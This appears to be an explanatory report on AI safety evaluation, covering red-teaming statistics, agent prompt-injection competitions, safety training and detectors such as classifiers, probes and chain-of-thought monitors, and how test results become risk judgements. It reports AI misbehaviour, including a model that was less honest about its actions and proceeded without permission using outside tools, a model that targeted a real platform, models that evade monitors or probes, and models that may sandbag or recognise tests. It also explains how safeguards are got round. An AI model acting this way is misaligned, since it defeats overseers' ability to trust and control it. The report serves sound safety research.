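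Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Requests also differ from each other. If a model always complies with one harmful request in a hundred and never with the other 99, its average compliance rate is 1%. Trying each request a hundred times would still succeed on only 1% of them, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. We therefore can't predict how a model will hold up against persistent attackers from its average on single attempts.

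Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each study measures its quantity accurately. Published comparisons often violate the first condition. In one, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older method had a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

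Repeated attempts can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave one older model 50 chances to answer each of 160 unaltered requests, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attack's apparent strength came from repetition.

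The choice of requests also affects a model's score. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score even though it is no less safe.

Then there is the judge. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

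measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × a) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − a))

If attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, a judge can still report different success rates for them. Suppose that on the first system the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second it recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16%, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the second looks clearly safer. Judges' errors do vary between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an older Claude model with a harmless habit that two judges often mistook for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

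False alarms matter most when the true failure rate is low, so the quality of the judge will matter more as developers reduce that rate from around half of attempts to around 1%. If a system fails in 1% of attempts, and its judge detects 90% of these failures but also wrongly counts 2% of the harmless responses, the measured rate is nearly 3%. About two thirds of the recorded failures are then false alarms.

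### The 2025 competition and its successors

The competition that Casper and Mindermann cite ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it together with several leading AI companies. Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants attacked AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or payment software. The tools were simulated, and the organisers hid the models' names. Each of the 44 scenarios included a policy for the agent and a specific violation that participants tried to make it commit, such as disclosing another patient's medical record. AI judges made the first decisions, and participants could appeal to human experts.

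Every model broke its policy more than once in every kind of scenario. Attacks that hid instructions in material the agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that tested only planted instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the user from learning about it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether it was hidden from the user.

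| | 2025 competition | Successor, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes ÷ attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The two competitions differ too much for the last row to show a year without progress. The successor tested newer models, used only the kind of attack that had worked best in 2025, and required concealment. The rate within each competition also depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues give an overall rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They define their rate per user session, which may explain the gap, and averaging across models could also contribute. In the successor, participants could see an agent's response before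 deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded.

"Over 60,000 exploits" is a count of successful attempts, many of which were variations on the same idea, so there may be far fewer distinct weaknesses. The competition had 22 systems, although Casper and Mindermann give the number as 19. The 19 belong to a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built afterwards from 4,700 of the attacks, which included some models that had not been in the competition. On that benchmark, most agents failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

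Differences between models are more informative, because the models in one competition faced the same scenarios and judges. In the successor, rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. Dziemian and colleagues think the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models, since similar numbers of people attacked most of them. In the 2025 ranking, OpenAI's o3 may also have an inflated rate because it joined late, when participants had already worked out good attacks.

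Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker seldom has. Casper and Mindermann write that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. The two statements are compatible, since the competition probably overstates how often a poorly informed attacker would succeed with a single attempt but cannot establish the most that a better funded or more patient attacker could do.

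The competition has since become a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest on agents as companies deploy them, which would remove the main limitation of simulated tools. Reflection calls this contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, but it is a co-sponsor.

### One subfield or several?

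These competitions are a good reason to treat the work as one subfield. Human participants searched for attacks, as in a red-team exercise, and the organisers turned the successful ones into benchmarks that researchers can run automatically. The companies received the attacks on their own models. Findings also carry over between models, since attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Separate communities would have to discover such weaknesses twice and would probably repeat each other's mistakes with judges.

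Finding failures and measuring how often they occur require testers to work differently. Someone looking for unknown weaknesses should drop unpromising ideas and pursue promising ones, while someone estimating a failure rate has to stick to a sample chosen beforehand. Otherwise the rate mostly reflects what the tester found interesting. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming is an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

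A failed search is also much weaker evidence than a successful one. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the successor's main rounds. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, which is about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of finding a weakness, 320 independent attempts would miss it about one time in five, while 1,000 would almost certainly find it. Across all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants had not run out of things to find.

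Social harms are a stronger reason for separate specialisms. A security expert can tell whether a record leaked, but is no better than anyone else at judging whether an answer demeans a religious minority. People from that minority may be better judges, though they may also disagree with each other. Automation does not solve this because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, the programs that score offensive replies learn from existing datasets, which cover only some kinds of offence.

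Some social harms don't involve an attacker. Casper and Mindermann recall that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive flattery in its GPT-4o model, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. Finding such a problem requires ordinary conversations, perhaps over weeks, and testers who can recognise dependence or self-harm.

It seems best to share search methods, judges and statistics across one subfield, and to let people who know each harm define it and set the threat model. A single team that does everything will tend to test for what its members already know how to find.

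### Is red-teaming too vague to reassure anyone?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting much. Their main example is the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws. The definition did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, or what should happen afterwards. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that red-teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and investors, which gives companies a reason to advertise it whether or not it finds much. The US government has since rescinded the order, but any rule that relies on the term will have the same problem.

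Practitioners have replied by describing what they do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" and responds with case studies and the scheme Microsoft's red team uses to describe each threat. This shows that a company can define its own exercises properly, but the paper is less useful to outsiders because Microsoft chooses both the threats and the cases it publishes. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and they offer their planning questions to try to repair the practice.

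Another reply is that red-teaming is meant to find problems, not to reassure anyone, and even a vaguely planned exercise can uncover a serious flaw. This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to improve products, but anyone who makes it concedes the critics' main point. When an exercise finds nothing, the result is meaningful only if readers know who searched, for what, with what access and for how long. The 2023 order would have made developers of high-risk models share the results of their red-team tests. Without a minimum standard for the search, a developer could run a weak one and truthfully report that it had found very little.

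## Why are safety training and detection usually studied apart?

When a red team finds a way to get dangerous help out of a model, the developer can change the model or try to catch the people who ask for that help. Large developers do both. OpenAI's 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection of abuse. Yet researchers tend to work on either training or detection, and the main research agendas mostly list them under different headings. The division is convenient because the two have different measures of success and need different data. It becomes a problem when both protections fail on the same requests, or when developers use a detector's output to train the model.

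### Forms of safety training

The earliest place to intervene is the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biological hazards. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. They then kept the training documents that contained hardly any of these terms, which were over 90% of the total, and passed the rest to a small classifier that distinguished risky biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged.

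The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after pre-training.

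These results come from tests of factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A more practical limit is that filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A model with web search might therefore look up what it never learned, though the user could have searched for it too.

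Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text when only a paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of around 30. The gap grew with model size, which is encouraging, but these models are very small by current standards. The factor of 7,000 doesn't measure how much computing power an attacker would need, because an attacker can retrain the model on medical text directly. In a separate test of hostile fine-tuning, token filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

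In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This contradicted some researchers' worry that a model needs to know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

Filtering training data seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. "Filtering" can also mean very different things. For its Beam model, Reflection removed personal data and sexual content but left filters for individual harms to future work. A buyer who reads "we filter our training data" should therefore ask what the developer removed.

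After pre-training, developers mostly rely on feedback. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the first model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. With AI feedback, another model does some or all of the judging, based on principles that people have written. This is easier to scale up. But both versions depend on the judge recognising good answers, and if the judge rates confident mistakes highly, the model will learn to make them.

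Adversarial training trains a model on its own failures, but trainers don't have to find a prompt that causes each one. In the latent version, they disturb the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Adversarial training works best on failures that the trainers can provoke. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which a model misbehaved only when its prompt contained a secret trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training together could fail to remove that behaviour.

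Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that trains a model on a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones. Training keeps the activations for the harmless examples roughly unchanged and pushes those for the harmful examples in an unrelated direction, so the model can no longer process the harmful material properly. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, unlike filtering, stopped their models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Like other unlearning methods, it does not survive much retraining, probably because fine-tuning tends to hide an ability rather than remove it.

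### Forms of detection

A classifier is a program that reads text and estimates the probability that it is harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system can block the exchange or send it for a closer look. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Attackers got around it by scattering a request across harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question.

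Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. If the new classifier were no better than the old pair, we would expect about four weaknesses in that many queries, and would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

The single classifier also took 50% more compute to run, so the team put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of exchanges. The final version of the system uses a fortieth of the single classifier's compute. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the first generation had refused 0.38%. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found no single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological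 and nuclear weapons. These are Anthropic's own results, though experts outside its bounty programme broke an intermediate version with considerable effort and automated tools.

The cheap first stage, together with newer models and other technical improvements, had already cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes cut what remained by a factor of about eight. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations rather than its text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

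score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its products.

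They also found that probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training examples. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, presumably because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that scored short stretches of text and used the highest score missed only 3% of these attacks, but it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

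A third kind of detector reads the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, known as the chain of thought. The detector is usually another language model that looks for signs of bad intent, which can be as blunt as "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. A model with the standard architecture has to use its written text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and it may think aloud out of habit on easier tasks. Only the first reason would make it difficult for a model to hide its reasoning on purpose, and even then the model might leave out the incriminating part.

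The evidence on GPT-6 Astra fits this distinction. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade the monitors when testers told them to, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That range of tasks could grow if models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which could allow this by running the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. The experts were mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further.

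Provenance marks on AI-made content are either watermarks, hidden patterns in the content itself, or metadata attached to the file. For child safety and image-based abuse, Casper and Mindermann write that the main obstacle is getting such tools standardised and adopted. A mark can show where a picture came from but not whether it is harmful, and a missing mark shows very little because anyone can run an open-weight model that adds none.

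### Averages, misses and false alarms

Trainers usually judge a model by its average behaviour on a test set, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with, and by its scores on ordinary tasks. A detector can make two kinds of error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability of flagging a safe exchange, and the missed detection risk as the probability of failing to flag an unsafe one. Changing the threshold for flagging lowers one risk and raises the other.

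Safety training and detection can use nearly the same tool but need opposite settings, because the right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues used a detector to sort training documents and deliberately removed too many, because losing a harmless document matters little, while the model may learn something from a dangerous one that slips through.

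The need for data also keeps the communities apart. Researchers need real traffic to measure false alarms properly, and that traffic belongs to the companies. O'Brien and colleagues, who came from a non-profit, a government institute and a university, needed a lot of computing power but no user traffic. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists classifiers and monitors as a separate agenda, with an estimated 100 or more full-time staff, and describes the general approach as engineering. This agenda aims to prevent harm even if the underlying model remains vulnerable, so the people working on it have little reason to wait for better training.

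### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 100. The share of correct flags is called precision, and the general formula is:

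precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of requests that are malicious. People tend to overlook it and assume that a detector with a 1% false alarm rate is right about 99% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, calls this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

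Common test scores can hide how often a detector's alarms are false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it does not change when attacks become rarer. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised about 12 false alarms for every real attack it flagged. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

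The same detector's precision also depends on the choice of harmless cases. At the 2% base rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. This is a particular problem for cybersecurity, where defenders' questions closely resemble those of intruders.

We can also apply the formula to Anthropic's figures. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were malicious and a system flagged 5 in 10,000, at most a fifth of its flags could be correct. That would still be about twenty times the share for the detector in our example, and the system would bother far fewer people.

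The most direct way to raise precision is to reduce false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. If 1 in 1,000 interactions is an attack, 47.4% of the defence's interventions are justified. Another way is to run a second detector on each flagged request. If the second detector in our example were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 malicious and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, so about half of the flags would be correct. In practice, if the first detector wrongly flags a defender's question, the second is quite likely to do the same.

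The precision a developer needs depends on what happens after an output is flagged. Banning a customer requires strong evidence. A false alarm matters much less if the system runs another check or, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, has the model generate a new answer.

### Layers that fail together

The value of combining training and detection, as in any defence in depth, depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose training stops 90% of harmful attempts and detection catches 90%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the training. If failures are independent, detection catches 90 of those and 10 get through, or 1%. If the same attempts defeat both layers, all 100 get through, or 10%, and detection has added nothing. In general,

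share that gets through = share that beats training × share of those that also beats detection

Researchers need to measure how often the detector catches requests that beat the training, which can't be read off its score on a general test set. If 10% of harmful requests beat the training and the detector catches only half of those, 5% get through, even if it catches 90% of harmful requests overall.

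Dung and Mai show how much the assumption of independence matters when there are many layers. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, the combined failure rate is still 10%. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, mostly forms of training, and tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared. They leave monitoring out of the comparison but regard it as a promising extra layer because it works so differently.

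Layers that work differently can still share weaknesses, especially if they have a common origin. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when one family of models writes, defends and tests software, the models in all three roles may have the same blind spots. It cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. The same concern applies to Anthropic's classifiers, several of which are Claude models fine-tuned to guard other Claude models. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers appeared to pick up different signals, and that combining them worked better than either alone.

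Attackers also look for requests that get past every layer at once, so layers that seem to fail independently on a fixed test set may fail together under attack. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, filtering resisted retraining, and circuit breaking stopped the use of dangerous information in the prompt. Combining the two gave a stronger defence than either alone against several attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the information.

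### Training against a detector

Shah and colleagues warned that if a detector of bad behaviour is used to provide training feedback, the model may learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it, since either would avoid detection. Korbak and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that directly training the model's written reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The developer might then see fewer alarms even though the detector had become less reliable.

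This can happen by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how automated graders that influenced the reward saw the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that training only the final answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

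*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that developers should never train on such signals. The experimenters had a model write answers, scored its activations with a probe for harmfulness, and adjusted the weights to lower the score, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests. When they kept the probe fixed, the model learned to evade it and remained harmful. When they kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmful answers fell substantially, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

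However, the improved model rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for a chicken "bomb dish". That answer counts as a success when scored on average harmfulness, but a user with a legitimate question might get a confident answer to a different question. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and much more capable ones may be better at evading a probe.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) tries another safeguard, which is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can influence the score only through the text it writes. In that experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probe, although more intensive training might change this.

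These results probably do not carry over to written reasoning. To carry out a harmful plan, a model probably has to represent it somewhere in its activations, where a new probe could find it. But the model does not have to write the plan down unless the task is too hard to do without notes, and a better monitor cannot recover reasoning that was never written.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore proposes training models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor, without using feedback from the monitor. This avoids showing the model which monitor it would have to evade. The method still cannot guarantee that the model won't learn to write reasoning that only looks open.

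Developers can at least check whether training has made a model harder to monitor. OpenAI has released a set of tests for how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, and has added results for several older models to those models' published documentation. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training could return to an earlier version. But if the training greatly improved the model's behaviour, the developer might reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor. To decide, the developer needs the trainers' results and the detection team's results for the same version of the model.

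## How do tests of dangerous capabilities become judgements about risk?

A developer that has trained a model and set up monitoring still has to decide whether to release it, or whether to keep training it. Test results alone can't settle this. If a model passes a hard biology exam, the developer still doesn't know how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do. Getting from test results to a decision takes several steps, and people from quite different professions carry them out.

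### From threat model to decision

| Step | Question | Who mostly supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause harm, and how? | Specialists in biology, computer security and other fields |
| Capability test | Can the model do the dangerous part? | Machine-learning evaluators in companies, government institutes and non-profits |
| Elicitation | Did the test bring out the model's best performance? | The same evaluators, with people who fine-tune models |
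| Propensity test | How often does the model do it when it could? | Alignment researchers |
| Human uplift study | How much better do people do with the model? | Experimental scientists and statisticians |
| Risk estimate | How likely is the harm, and how bad? | Risk analysts and forecasters |
| Threshold | How much is too much? | Developers, and increasingly regulators |
| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or stop? | Company leaders |

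AI safety researchers publish much more on the early steps than on the later ones. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers under capability evaluations and 13 under deception, but has no heading for uplift studies or risk estimates, partly because it leaves out misuse. Still, the people who write the tests are often not the ones who estimate risk from the results. Casper and Mindermann therefore want evaluation reports to record the system version, the test environment, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Without those assumptions, whoever estimates the risk has to guess why the evaluators thought the test mattered.

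To elicit a model's full abilities, evaluators can give it tools or test a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. If they skip this work, the model looks safer than it is.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why developers need to test propensity as well as capability. OpenAI had planned the model as the successor to GPT-6 Astra but cancelled its release in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. A test of the model's maximum capability would not have detected either problem. For misuse, capability usually matters more, because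 the harmful intent comes from the user.

### A risk model with invented numbers

Suppose analysts are worried about one kind of attack. Without the model, 40 people a year attempt it and 2% succeed. With the model, 5% succeed, and 50 people try, because some who would have given up now think they have a chance. Each success does $10 million of damage. All these numbers are invented.

extra harm per year = (attempts with the model × chance of success with it − attempts without it × chance of success without it) × harm per success

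= (50 × 0.05 − 40 × 0.02) × $10 million = $17 million

An uplift study can provide only the 5% and the 2%. The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Uncertain factor | Plausible range | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, with and without the model | From a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate | $1.7 million to $170 million |
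| Chance of success with the model | 3.3% to 8.4% | $8.5 million to $34 million |
| Harm per success | $5 million to $20 million | $8.5 million to $34 million |

The attempts could be off by a factor of 10 either way, and each of the other two factors changes the result by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they combine roughly like this:

(log of total factor)² = (log 10)² + (log 2)² + (log 2)²

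The total factor is about 12, so the extra harm could plausibly be from $1.4 million to about $210 million. An uplift study that established the chance of success exactly would only reduce the factor from 12 to 11, while learning the true number of attempts would reduce it to 2.7. In this example, good records of attempted attacks would help the analysts far more than a larger uplift study.

The expected harm is also much higher than the central estimate, because it includes the small chance of very bad outcomes. If the factor of 12 marks a 95% range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected harm is about $38 million, more than twice the central estimate. For a threat such as a pandemic, the harm per success could easily be the most uncertain factor instead, since an outbreak might end after a few cases or kill millions.

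### What the biology trial found

The largest public trial of AI uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

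Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

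In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is well within what chance would produce, so it would be a mistake to put minus 1.4 percentage points into the risk model and conclude that AI makes novices less dangerous. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet group's 6.6% as exact, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

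The interval is so wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate was typically 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main result was in, so it is better read as a reason for another trial than as a reliable measurement.

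The models did worst at the DNA task, where they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

Participants in the trial did most of their work with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, because GPT-5 reached them only in the seventh week. Newer models should make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove an obstacle that stopped many novices, but better text is less likely to improve manual skill. The trial is a useful baseline and shows that manual skill was still a barrier in 2025, but it can't establish how large the uplift is in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials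 and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder than the one they tested.

### Why hacking results look different

Recent tests of models' hacking ability have shown large gains. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger at cyber tasks than earlier models. They also report that scientists broadly expect similar abilities to spread within months, partly through open models. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework.

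The hacking results are consistent with the biology trial, because the trial measured what people could do with mid-2025 models, while the hacking tests measure what newer models can do by themselves. Biology had alarming capability results too. Casper and Mindermann cite a test in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions for such tests, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

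A capability test is a better guide to harm in hacking than in fields where a novice must follow the AI's instructions at a laboratory bench. An AI agent can run the hacking commands itself, on software much like the software it would attack outside the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how an OpenAI model targeted a real company's platform while trying to complete a task, so the ability extends beyond practice targets. A test can still overstate the danger if the practice network has no defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

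### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence about the model's actual alignment.

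Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, then

measured rate = (1 − 0.9) × 5% = 0.5%

The developer would underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten, and running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects propensity tests most. It also makes reassuring results from capability tests less reliable, because a model can hide an ability by sandbagging. But a model can't show an ability it lacks, so a capability test that finds something dangerous is still good evidence, even if the model knew it was being tested.

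Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that reveal a test to the model and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set limits beyond which work must stop. That is a sensible precaution, but a falling count is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped noticing the tests or just stopped mentioning them in its written reasoning.

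Even if models never recognised tests, the worst result found in testing would be only a lower bound on the worst case. If a failure does not occur in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials. An attacker deliberately looks for situations that differ from them, and no number of clean trials gives a limit on what a good attacker might find.

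### Thresholds

Companies usually attach their thresholds to capabilities rather than to estimates of harm, probably in part because estimates like the one above are too uncertain to enforce. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

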